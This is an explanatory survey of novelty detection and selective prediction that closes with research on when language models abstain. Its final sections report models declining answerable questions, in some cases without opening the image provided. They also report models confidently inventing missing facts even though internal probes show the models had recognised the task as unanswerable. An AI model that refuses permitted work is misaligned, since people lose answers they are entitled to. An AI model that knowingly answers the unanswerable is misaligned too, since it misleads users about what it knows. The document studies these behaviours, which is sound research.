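Unfamiliar inputs are much harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) defines *near* novelty as unseen classes that are similar in meaning to the known ones, and *far* novelty as inputs that differ substantially in content or type of image. The boundary is partly a convention. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as near to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but another 2026 study counts it as far.

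*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector that uses CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO: objects outside ImageNet's classes (near) | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures: surface patterns (far) | 0.967 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.842 | 60.1% |
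| CIFAR-100 | MNIST: handwritten digits (far) | 0.9997 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.918 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (far) | 1.000 | 0.0% |

The last column again assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images. Few operators would leave the first row's detector, which has an AUROC of 0.84, switched on. If a system received 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, the detector would stop it correctly about 39 times, miss 61 unfamiliar images and stop it needlessly 495 times.

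"Unfamiliar" also has a weaker meaning here than in the experiments with small networks. CLIP learned from a very large collection of captioned web images, which probably included many of the objects in the tests. Those objects are unfamiliar only because they are not on the list of permitted labels.

Progress on near novelty has been slow. *RankOOD* (2025), which compares 34 methods, reports the best result so far for near novelty on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but it improved AUROC by only 0.005 over the strongest earlier method.

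More accurate image classifiers are not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, all trained on ImageNet but with different techniques. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76%, more accurate versions tended to be better at detection (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, detection tended to get slightly worse as accuracy rose (−0.08). Some techniques that improve accuracy and generalization, such as training on blends of two images, seem to compress the network's features, so that those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

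This partly supports the claim that better generalization weakens the ability to stop, but the decline is small and depends on the detector. Some methods got much worse at detection, and at least one did not get worse at all. The study also kept the network's size and training data fixed, whereas Li and colleagues find that larger models with broader training are generally better at detection, because they learn more features that might distinguish a new object from the known ones. Their finding counts against the strong version of the argument.

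### When detection is learnable

Theory helps explain why near novelty is difficult. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a method trained only on familiar examples can, with enough of them, get as close as desired to the best possible detector. The method must succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, because the unfamiliar ones aren't known in advance.

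They proved that this is impossible if every combination is allowed. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. They also proved that, under certain conditions, detection is impossible even without overlap. The sensor whose training readings were 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 shows why. A reading of 5 might be normal but rare, or it might occur only when the machine is broken. The six readings fit both possibilities, so a detector that is right in one case will be wrong in the other.

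On the positive side, detection without overlap is learnable for fully connected ReLU networks if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are so many possible images that this is little help in practice. More usefully, Fang and colleagues show that far novelty is learnable under suitable conditions, while near novelty may not be. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one method to work everywhere.

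Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They relax the definition so that the number of examples needed can depend on the situation and need not have a limit known in advance. It is still not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. But if they are always more than some known distance apart, it works to accept an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. With a distance of 1, it would accept sensor readings from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, and reject both 5 and 100.

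The rule depends on knowing the distance, and on measuring it in a way that puts different things far apart. An engineer may know both the distance and how to measure it for a sensor reading, but for photographs a network has to learn the measure using only the familiar classes.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that this dependence on the familiar classes is a basic flaw. Confidence measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and feature distance measures whether the input produces unusual features. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

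To show how features can fail, the researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. The network had never needed to separate dogs from cats, and their features almost entirely overlapped. A detector that used Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. To find out how much information the features contained, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier fell more than 5% short of perfect separation on a hard near-novelty test.

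Neural networks can have low confidence on familiar inputs and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network rightly gives no single label high confidence, and detectors had trouble telling these familiar pictures from new ones. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped patterns as about familiar images. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

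The usual improvements do not remove the problem. Disagreement within an ensemble reflects a shortage of training data, so with enough familiar data the members would agree on almost all inputs, even though some inputs would still be unfamiliar. Adding an "anything else" class works only for things that resemble its examples. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice.

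Even a correct model of the familiar data can fail to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If familiar readings cluster symmetrically around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, the model rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Telling the two apart requires some idea of what unfamiliar readings look like.

The criticism is convincing about detection as these researchers define it, but a machine that must decide whether to stop should do so when its answer is likely to be wrong, not whenever the input comes from a new source. In one of their tests, a language network learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence-based detectors accepted more than 95% of the examples from a different collection, SNLI. The researchers count this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so the network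 may often have been right to answer. By contrast, any answer the other network gave about dogs would be wrong, because it could only call them cats, aeroplanes or trucks.

Training a classifier to generalize can make it harder to detect the unfamiliar inputs on which it should stop. Designers want a classifier to give the same answer for a blurred dog as for a sharp one, so they build and train it to ignore blur. The better this works, the less the classifier's outputs reveal that the image was blurred. Improving detection can also weaken generalization. In one experiment, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. A separate detector with its own features could avoid some of this conflict, but its designers would have to decide which differences should make the machine stop.

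## The theory of when a model should withhold an answer

A designer who wants a machine to stop when it is unsure must decide how unsure it has to be. That depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Researchers in pattern recognition worked out the basic rule long before deep learning. They call the ability to withhold an answer the *reject option*. *Selective prediction* is prediction by a model that has this option.

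### Chow's rule

The rule grew out of work in the 1950s on machines that recognise characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to decide which inputs to reject. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of

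p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p.

Abstaining always incurs a loss of c, while answering with confidence p incurs an expected loss of 1 − p. Answering is therefore better when 1 − p is less than c, and the two options are equally good when 1 − p equals c. This gives *Chow's rule*, under which a model answers only when its confidence is at least 1 − c.

If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, c is 0.2 and the confidence threshold for answering is 80%. The network that Kang and colleagues trained to abstain had the same threshold. If an exam gives no marks for either a blank or a wrong answer, c is 1 and a guess is never worse than a blank.

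The rule doesn't require exact probabilities. When c is 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). But an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold leads to the wrong decision. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class can give a better trade-off.

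People often cannot say how much worse an error is than an abstention. A hospital, for instance, may have no common unit for a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time. It might instead set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases the system must answer and minimise the errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The system ranks inputs by their expected error and answers those below a threshold, sometimes choosing at random whether to answer inputs tied at the threshold. All three approaches therefore depend on ranking the inputs correctly.

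### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that a system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is good, also lowers selective risk. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs. It gets 18 of the 900 familiar ones wrong (2%) and 60 of the 100 unfamiliar ones (60%). If it answers everything, its error rate is 7.8%. The table shows the effect of rejecting different inputs. In every row except the last, the rejected inputs are assumed to have the same error rate as others of their kind.

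| Inputs rejected | Answers | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 78 | 100% | 7.8% | 78 |
| 30 unfamiliar | 970 | 60 | 97% | 6.2% | 66 |
| 39 unfamiliar, 45 familiar | 916 | about 54 | 91.6% | 5.9% | about 71 |
| All 100 unfamiliar | 900 | 18 | 90% | 2.0% | 38 |
| Exactly the 78 it would get wrong | 922 | 0 | 92.2% | 0% | about 16 |

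Rejecting all unfamiliar inputs removes 60 of the 78 errors, but also 40 right answers. Rejecting only 30 of those inputs leaves most of the errors. The third row uses the detection rates from the hard ImageNet test of near novelty. A system with those rates abstains almost as often as one with a perfect detector, but its answers are wrong about three times as often.

Answering an unfamiliar input costs 0.6 on average, so even with perfect detection, rejecting these inputs saves money only if the cost of abstaining, c, is below 0.6. At c = 0.7, rejecting all of them would cost 88 in total, compared with 78 for answering everything.

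The last row shows the ideal selector that Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use as a benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* It accepts every right answer before any wrong one, so a classifier with 92.2% accuracy could answer 92.2% of inputs without an error. Their *selective classification gap* is the difference in accuracy between this ideal and a real system at the same coverage. In this example, a perfect novelty detector still leaves a gap of 2 percentage points because it accepts the 18 familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

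### The price of never being wrong

The example assumes that someone knows the error rate on unfamiliar inputs, but people rarely do. Learning theorists have therefore asked what guarantees are possible without knowing it.

The strictest guarantee is to make no errors at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner answers only when all the candidate rules that fit its data agree, so it makes no errors if the true rule is one of the candidates. They proved that no other learner with the same guarantee can answer more inputs, because where two fitting rules disagree, the true rule might be the one that contradicts the learner's answer.

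The price is lost coverage. Suppose that there are F possible rules, at least as many possible inputs, and m training examples. With probability 1 − δ, the cautious learner rejects at most this share of new inputs from the training distribution:

(F × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

An ordinary learner picks any rule that fits and always answers. The corresponding limit on its error rate is (ln F + ln(1/δ)) / m, which contains only the logarithm of F. With 10,000 training examples and δ at 5%, the limits are:

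| Possible rules | Ordinary learner's error rate, at most | Cautious learner's rejection rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 7.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.11% | 13.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 69.3% |

These are upper limits, and a cautious learner may do much better. But El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which rejection does grow in proportion to the number of rules. Each rule in that case labels exactly one input positive, so a negative example can eliminate only one rule.

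With infinitely many rules, the formula sets no limit. The cautious learner has to reject everything in the worst case for straight-line boundaries, where the inputs lie on two arcs that curve towards each other and the true boundary passes between them. A new point on an arc always lies outside the polygon formed by the training points on that arc, so some line that fits the data could still separate it from those points. If the inputs instead come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the rejection rate falls towards zero as training examples accumulate.

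For straight-line boundaries, the cautious learner is also practical to build. It adds the new input to the training data, first with one label and then with the other. If a straight line can still separate the classes in both cases, the data don't determine the label, so the learner abstains.

A cautious learner is guaranteed to make no errors on any input, however unfamiliar, as long as the true rule stays the same. The limit on how often it declines to answer holds only for inputs like those in training, so after a large shift it might never answer.

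El-Yaniv and Wiener assumed that some rule is perfect. In a follow-up, *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011), they dropped this assumption and aimed only to match the best available rule on the inputs the learner answers. The share of inputs it rejects again shrinks with more data, at a rate that depends on how widely the nearly best rules disagree. Following the strategy exactly is computationally hard, so they used an approximation.

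### Learners that ask for the answer

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduces *KWIK learning*, named after the title, in which inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then receives the right answer, possibly with noise. The whole run fails if the learner gives one wrong answer, and the number of "don't knows" must stay below a fixed limit.

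One of their examples is a bar with ten regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from each evening's guest list whether a fight will break out. It answers only when every pair of instigator and peacemaker that fits the evidence gives the same prediction. Otherwise it says "don't know" and is then told whether there was a fight, which eliminates at least one pair. There are 90 possible pairs, so it says "don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each guest list separately might have to say it 1,024 times.

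Learners that must never be wrong, including KWIK learners, may have to abstain a number of times that grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no features. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyses learners that are allowed some mistakes in order to abstain less often.

Li, Littman and Walsh designed KWIK learning mainly for exploration, where "I don't know" is a reason to act. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly crosses a network in which the best path has a cost of 12. An agent that makes plausible guesses about unknown costs settles on a path with a cost of 13 and never discovers the better one, while an agent that keeps track of which costs it has not learned tries the unfamiliar path. Trying the unfamiliar option is sensible when a bad result does little harm, as in this network, but it could be dangerous for a robot near people.

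### How Rejectron handles arbitrary inputs

A cautious learner has to allow for every input that might arrive, which is partly why it may reject so much. A learner can do better if it sees a batch of the new inputs before it decides what to reject, even without their labels. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the new inputs may come from any source, including an adversary who has studied the trained classifier. The algorithm, called *Rejectron*, works like this:

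1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same class of rules for an alternative that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a chosen share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which they disagree. Then repeat step 2 with the inputs that remain.
4. When no alternative disagrees on more than ε, stop. Use the original classifier on all inputs that no alternative has ruled out.

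An ordinary training program can carry out step 2. If there are n training examples, the program receives n + 1 copies of each with the classifier's label, and one copy of each remaining new input with the opposite label. The extra copies make a single disagreement on a training example outweigh any number of disagreements on the new inputs.

To prove the guarantee, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true rule belongs to the class and does not change between training and use. The true rule therefore fits the training data and is one of the alternatives in the search. When the search ends, the true rule disagrees with the classifier on at most ε of the new inputs, and these disagreements are the classifier's remaining errors. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects new inputs of the same kind.

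The two limits depend on the number of examples and on the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of its richness. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane. For such lines, with 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled examples, the formula limits rejections to about 5.5% of familiar inputs and errors to about 11% of new ones, with 95% probability. Halving these limits takes roughly four times as much data, whereas twice as much would be enough to halve the usual limit on errors when there is no shift. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes of rules, no algorithm can do substantially better.

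There is no such limit on how many of the new inputs Rejectron rejects, and it may reject all of them if they have nothing in common with the training data. The guarantee also depends on the true rule being in the class. If the best rule in the class is wrong 2% of the time, no method can guarantee that both the error rate on new inputs and the rejection rate on familiar ones stay below 5%.

Rejectron needs a batch of unlabelled inputs, so it is better suited to sorting a day's uploads than to controlling a car. But an experiment with handwritten letters shows why the batch is useful. The training data contained eight lower-case letters. In one test, half the inputs were capitals, and in another, half were near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and reject at the same time, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals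 and 77% in the test with near-copies. A simplified version of Rejectron, with a suitable threshold, kept both errors and needless rejections low in both tests. The near-copies looked suspicious only as a large cluster, which a method can detect only if it examines the inputs together.

### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended Rejectron to systems that take a series of actions. The learner imitates an expert, using full demonstrations from a training environment but only recordings of the situations the expert passed through in a new one. For example, a car company might have complete data from its own test fleet but only dashcam footage from another city, without the steering commands.

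The algorithm, SeqRejectron, keeps all the policies that match the demonstrations, then selects one to carry out and some of the others as validators. The system stops at the first step where any validator would take a different action. Each set of validators it draws can be small, however long the task is and however many policies there are. With n recordings from each environment, the limits on needless stops and on added harm before stopping both shrink roughly in proportion to √(log N / n), where N is the number of possible policies.

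Goel and colleagues count only the harm that occurs before the system stops. Their example is a car that has learned to drive on dry roads and pulls over in a blizzard. But the car never learned to pull over on ice. The guarantee covers the decision to stop, so engineers still have to provide a safe way of stopping.

### Selective prediction on shifted data

Experiments on neural networks usually rely on confidence scores instead of comparing all the rules that fit. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), an early study of language models, trained BERT to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD collection. It then tested BERT on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another source, such as news articles or trivia.

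By abstaining whenever its confidence was low, the model could answer 48% of the questions and get 80% of those right. An ideal selector could have answered 75% at the same accuracy. The model fell short because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on different questions. At 60% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other questions. Any single threshold therefore accepted too many unfamiliar questions compared with familiar ones.

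Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, simple model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities, and they trained it on SQuAD questions and questions from one unfamiliar source. On a mixture that included a different unfamiliar source, it raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy. It helped most when the two unfamiliar sources were similar, so developers still had to foresee roughly what kind of unfamiliar questions BERT would face.

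Rejecting every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, because the model correctly answered 40–50% of the questions from most of the other sources. The researchers note that older language programs had a "natural ability to abstain". SHRDLU, from 1972, recognised sentences that it could not parse, and QUALM, from 1977, gave no answer if it found no chain of reasoning to support one. These programs fit the argument's first premise, though they could handle far fewer questions.

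Rabanser and Papernot later attributed the gap between real systems and the ideal to five sources: unpredictable labels, a model too limited to learn the true pattern, poor ranking, too little data, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Rescaling the confidence scores does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes how the inputs rank. In the 1,000-input example, halving every confidence score and the threshold would not change which inputs are rejected.

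*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers on artificial data, on small photographs with five levels of corruption, and on cancer images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. The further the data shifted, the wider the gap between the classifiers and the ideal. The study's explanation is that abstention no longer picks out the difficult inputs under shift. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the gap also tends to grow when a classifier makes more errors. A classifier that rejected inputs at random would have a gap of 5 points at low coverage if its accuracy were 95%, and 40 points if its accuracy were 60%.

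Two methods from 2026 aim for guarantees that still hold after a shift. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses unlabelled inputs from the new setting and either certifies a limit on selective risk or refuses to certify one. A system that rejects everything cannot obtain a certificate. The method assumes that no kind of input is more than B times as common in use as in training, for some known number B. If night-time photographs made up 1% of the training data and 10% of the inputs in use, B would have to be at least 10. If the training data contained none, no value of B would be large enough, so the guarantee does not cover entirely new kinds of input.

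*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) is meant to keep selective risk below a set limit after each of several changes in conditions, for language models that choose among fixed options. The model may receive labelled examples after each change, but it is updated only if the update improves accuracy under the new conditions without reducing it under earlier ones. Because the labels arrive late, the system's first decisions after a change depend on what it learned before.

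### Whether richer models must abstain more

These results let us state precisely the claim that generalization erodes stopping. In the sensor example, the cautious learner abstained on more readings once it considered bounded intervals as well as thresholds. In general, a learner that answers only when all the rules that fit the data agree must abstain at least as often when its class of rules grows. Every rule that fit before is still in the larger class, so new rules can add disagreement but not remove it.

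As the number of rules grows, how much more the model must abstain depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee is zero errors, doubling the number of rules can double the limit on rejections. SeqRejectron's limits depend on the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so going from a thousand policies to a million raises them only by a factor of about 1.4.

Even the logarithm of the number of possible settings is large for a neural network. A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. By Goel and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing at most 10% needless stops in such a network, with 95% probability, would take about three trillion demonstrations. Developers usually train a single network instead, and it answers every input, including those where other settings that fit the data equally well would give a different answer. The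 claim is right in this sense, because a richer class of models can leave more inputs undecided and ordinary training doesn't teach the network to abstain on them.

But a learner that considers a narrow class of rules abstains less only because it assumes more, and the assumption may be false. Li, Littman and Walsh give an example in which a learner sees that the input 2 gives 2 and the input 8 gives 4. If it considers only straight lines, it is certain that the input 1 gives 5/3. If it also considers rules that measure the distance to an unknown point, the distance to 4 also fits the data and gives 3 for the input 1, so the learner abstains. The right answer is 3, so the learner that considered only straight lines would have been certain of a wrong answer.

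The precise version also assumes a fixed set of training data, but developers usually train larger models on more data. More data can eliminate rules faster than a richer class adds them, at least for the kinds of input the data include. On kinds of input the data leave out, the additional rules may still disagree.

In practice, selective prediction systems rank inputs by confidence and tolerate some errors, and the result does not mean that richer networks are worse at this. Rabanser and Papernot found that limited model capacity can account for a substantial part of the gap. A model that estimates the true probabilities better makes fewer errors on the inputs it accepts, and its confidence tends to better indicate which answers are right. Rabanser and Papernot therefore recommend larger models as one way to improve selective prediction, along with separate measures against distribution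 shift.

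## Whether language models abstain when they should

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", asking for a missing detail, or pointing out a mistake in the question. Its training and instructions determine when it does this, unless someone adds a separate confidence threshold.

### Abstaining and refusing

A chatbot may reply "I can't help with that" whether it is asked how to forge a passport or what a stranger had for breakfast. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish *safety refusal*, where a model declines because answering would be unsafe, from *epistemic abstention*, where it declines because it cannot answer reliably. Only epistemic abstention bears on the fail-stop argument, since a model may refuse for safety reasons to answer a question it could answer reliably.

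Abstention and safety refusal also differ inside the models. Lim and colleagues found an abstention pattern of internal activity, which distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and a refusal pattern, which distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They then asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra) and strengthened one pattern at a time. When they strengthened the abstention pattern, the models denied that any such person existed. When they strengthened the refusal pattern, one model replied that it could not provide the information, and another described itself as a harmless assistant. However, the patterns overlap, and weakening abstention also weakened safety refusals, so developers who adjust one behaviour need to recheck the other.

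Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, list six situations that call for abstention:

| Situation | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | How many people will live on Mars in 2150? | Nobody knows |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won two |
| Missing context | A vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should my dog get? | How much does the dog weigh? |
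| Unclear intent | What is the population of Georgia? | The country or the US state? |
| Stale facts | Who won last night's match? | My information may be out of date |
| Subjective question | Is it wrong to eat meat? | That depends on one's values |

They count any reply that avoids a definite answer as abstention, including one that answers part of the question and explains what is missing.

### What AbstentionBench found

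AbstentionBench consists of 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The researchers created some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the facts stated before the question in mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models' scores mean little.

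The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. When the models abstained, they were usually right to do so.

To find out which parts of training matter, the researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a saved copy from each stage:

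1. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers, improved abstention in most situations but made it much worse when context was missing. The researchers suspect that the examples included few questions of that kind.
2. *Preference training*, which favours the answers that people prefer, generally brought further improvement.
3. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced abstention.

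Training for step-by-step reasoning also reduced abstention. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. When the researchers allowed one of them to reason at greater length, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one dataset and fell on another. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results.

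Both kinds of model improved when a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, described the situations that call for abstention. Recall rose without many more needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### Results for 2026 models

The models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025 or before. Tests of newer models suggest that they behave differently, though these tests use different questions, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Every question offered four answers and an option to abstain. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one,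 so that abstaining was the only correct choice. The last column below is calculated from the rates they report.

| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer missing | Accuracy when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
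| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | about 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false. That is harsh, because a model that does not know an obscure finding is right to abstain even if the answer is on the list. Astra looks more like a cautious selective predictor, which answers few questions and makes few errors.

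The small difference between the first two columns is more worrying. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Lack of knowledge can explain part of this, since a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing. But Terra chose the right answer 52% of the time when it was listed. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so Terra probably had the relevant knowledge for about a third of the questions. When the right answer was removed, it still chose a wrong one almost every time. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem by making models more likely to choose an answer. Language models also wrote the questions, and no Arctic scientist checked them.

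Current models do better at abstaining when the evidence is plainly insufficient. *EarthRecord* (November 2026), a test on four decades of satellite images, includes 12 questions that the available evidence cannot settle. Each model tried each question three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, while Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

The same test found clear over-abstention. On questions about recognising what an image shows, GPT-6 Astra declined in 39% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%, mostly without opening an image. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 28 of these questions in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those 28 correctly every time, so at least some of them were answerable.

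Changes that make a model abstain more on unanswerable questions often make it answer fewer answerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested single models and multi-agent systems on questions with images. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, moving from a single model to agents working in sequence raised correct abstention on one dataset from 53% to 91%, but cut accuracy on answerable questions from 66% to 46%.

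### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for blank answers. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The same four researchers published their argument about grading in *Nature* in April 2026.

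Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

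p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. The scheme is Chow's rule expressed in exam marks. The table gives the expected score for answering:

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Lose 1 point (t = 0.5) | Lose 3 points (t = 0.75) | Lose 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
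| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The choice of grading can reverse a ranking. On the Arctic questions with the right answer listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol was right on about 58% of all questions and wrong on about 42%, while Astra was right on about 34% and wrong on only 3%. Sol ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error subtracts 1 point, Astra ranks higher, with an average of about 0.31 points per question compared with about 0.15 for Sol.

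Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise the test does not define how cautious a model should be, and developers may never agree on a fair penalty for wrong answers. They also want this change made to the well-known tests, because a few extra tests for false statements would not outweigh all those that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than it gave an answer rated fair despite a false statement.

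The arithmetic proves what a good test-taker would do, but not that test scores made the models guess. Developers also train models for honesty, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports that this has narrowed the gap. It also cites a 2025 index that penalises errors, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that always abstained would have scored zero, matching or beating the other 33. The Tülu result is more direct evidence about the cause, because abstention fell in the final training stage, which rewarded correct answers.

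### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Several experiments suggest that models often answer for reasons other than failing to detect that something is missing. If that failure were the only reason, better incentives would not help much. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues gave five reasoning models mathematics problems that people or programs had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". When the models did not correctly abstain, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

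The researchers then interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it could abstain correctly at one of these interruptions. They also trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the problem was solvable. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most models.

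A probe can show that the information is present without showing that the model uses it. It might also pick up superficial traces of how the questions were altered. A stronger test is to change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, did this with impossible tasks such as computing the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models with up to 70 billion parameters, they found a pattern of activity that separates possible tasks from impossible ones before the model writes anything. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the models more or less likely to treat the task as invalid. The pattern is almost unrelated to the one behind safety refusals, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not automatically make this pattern trigger a refusal.

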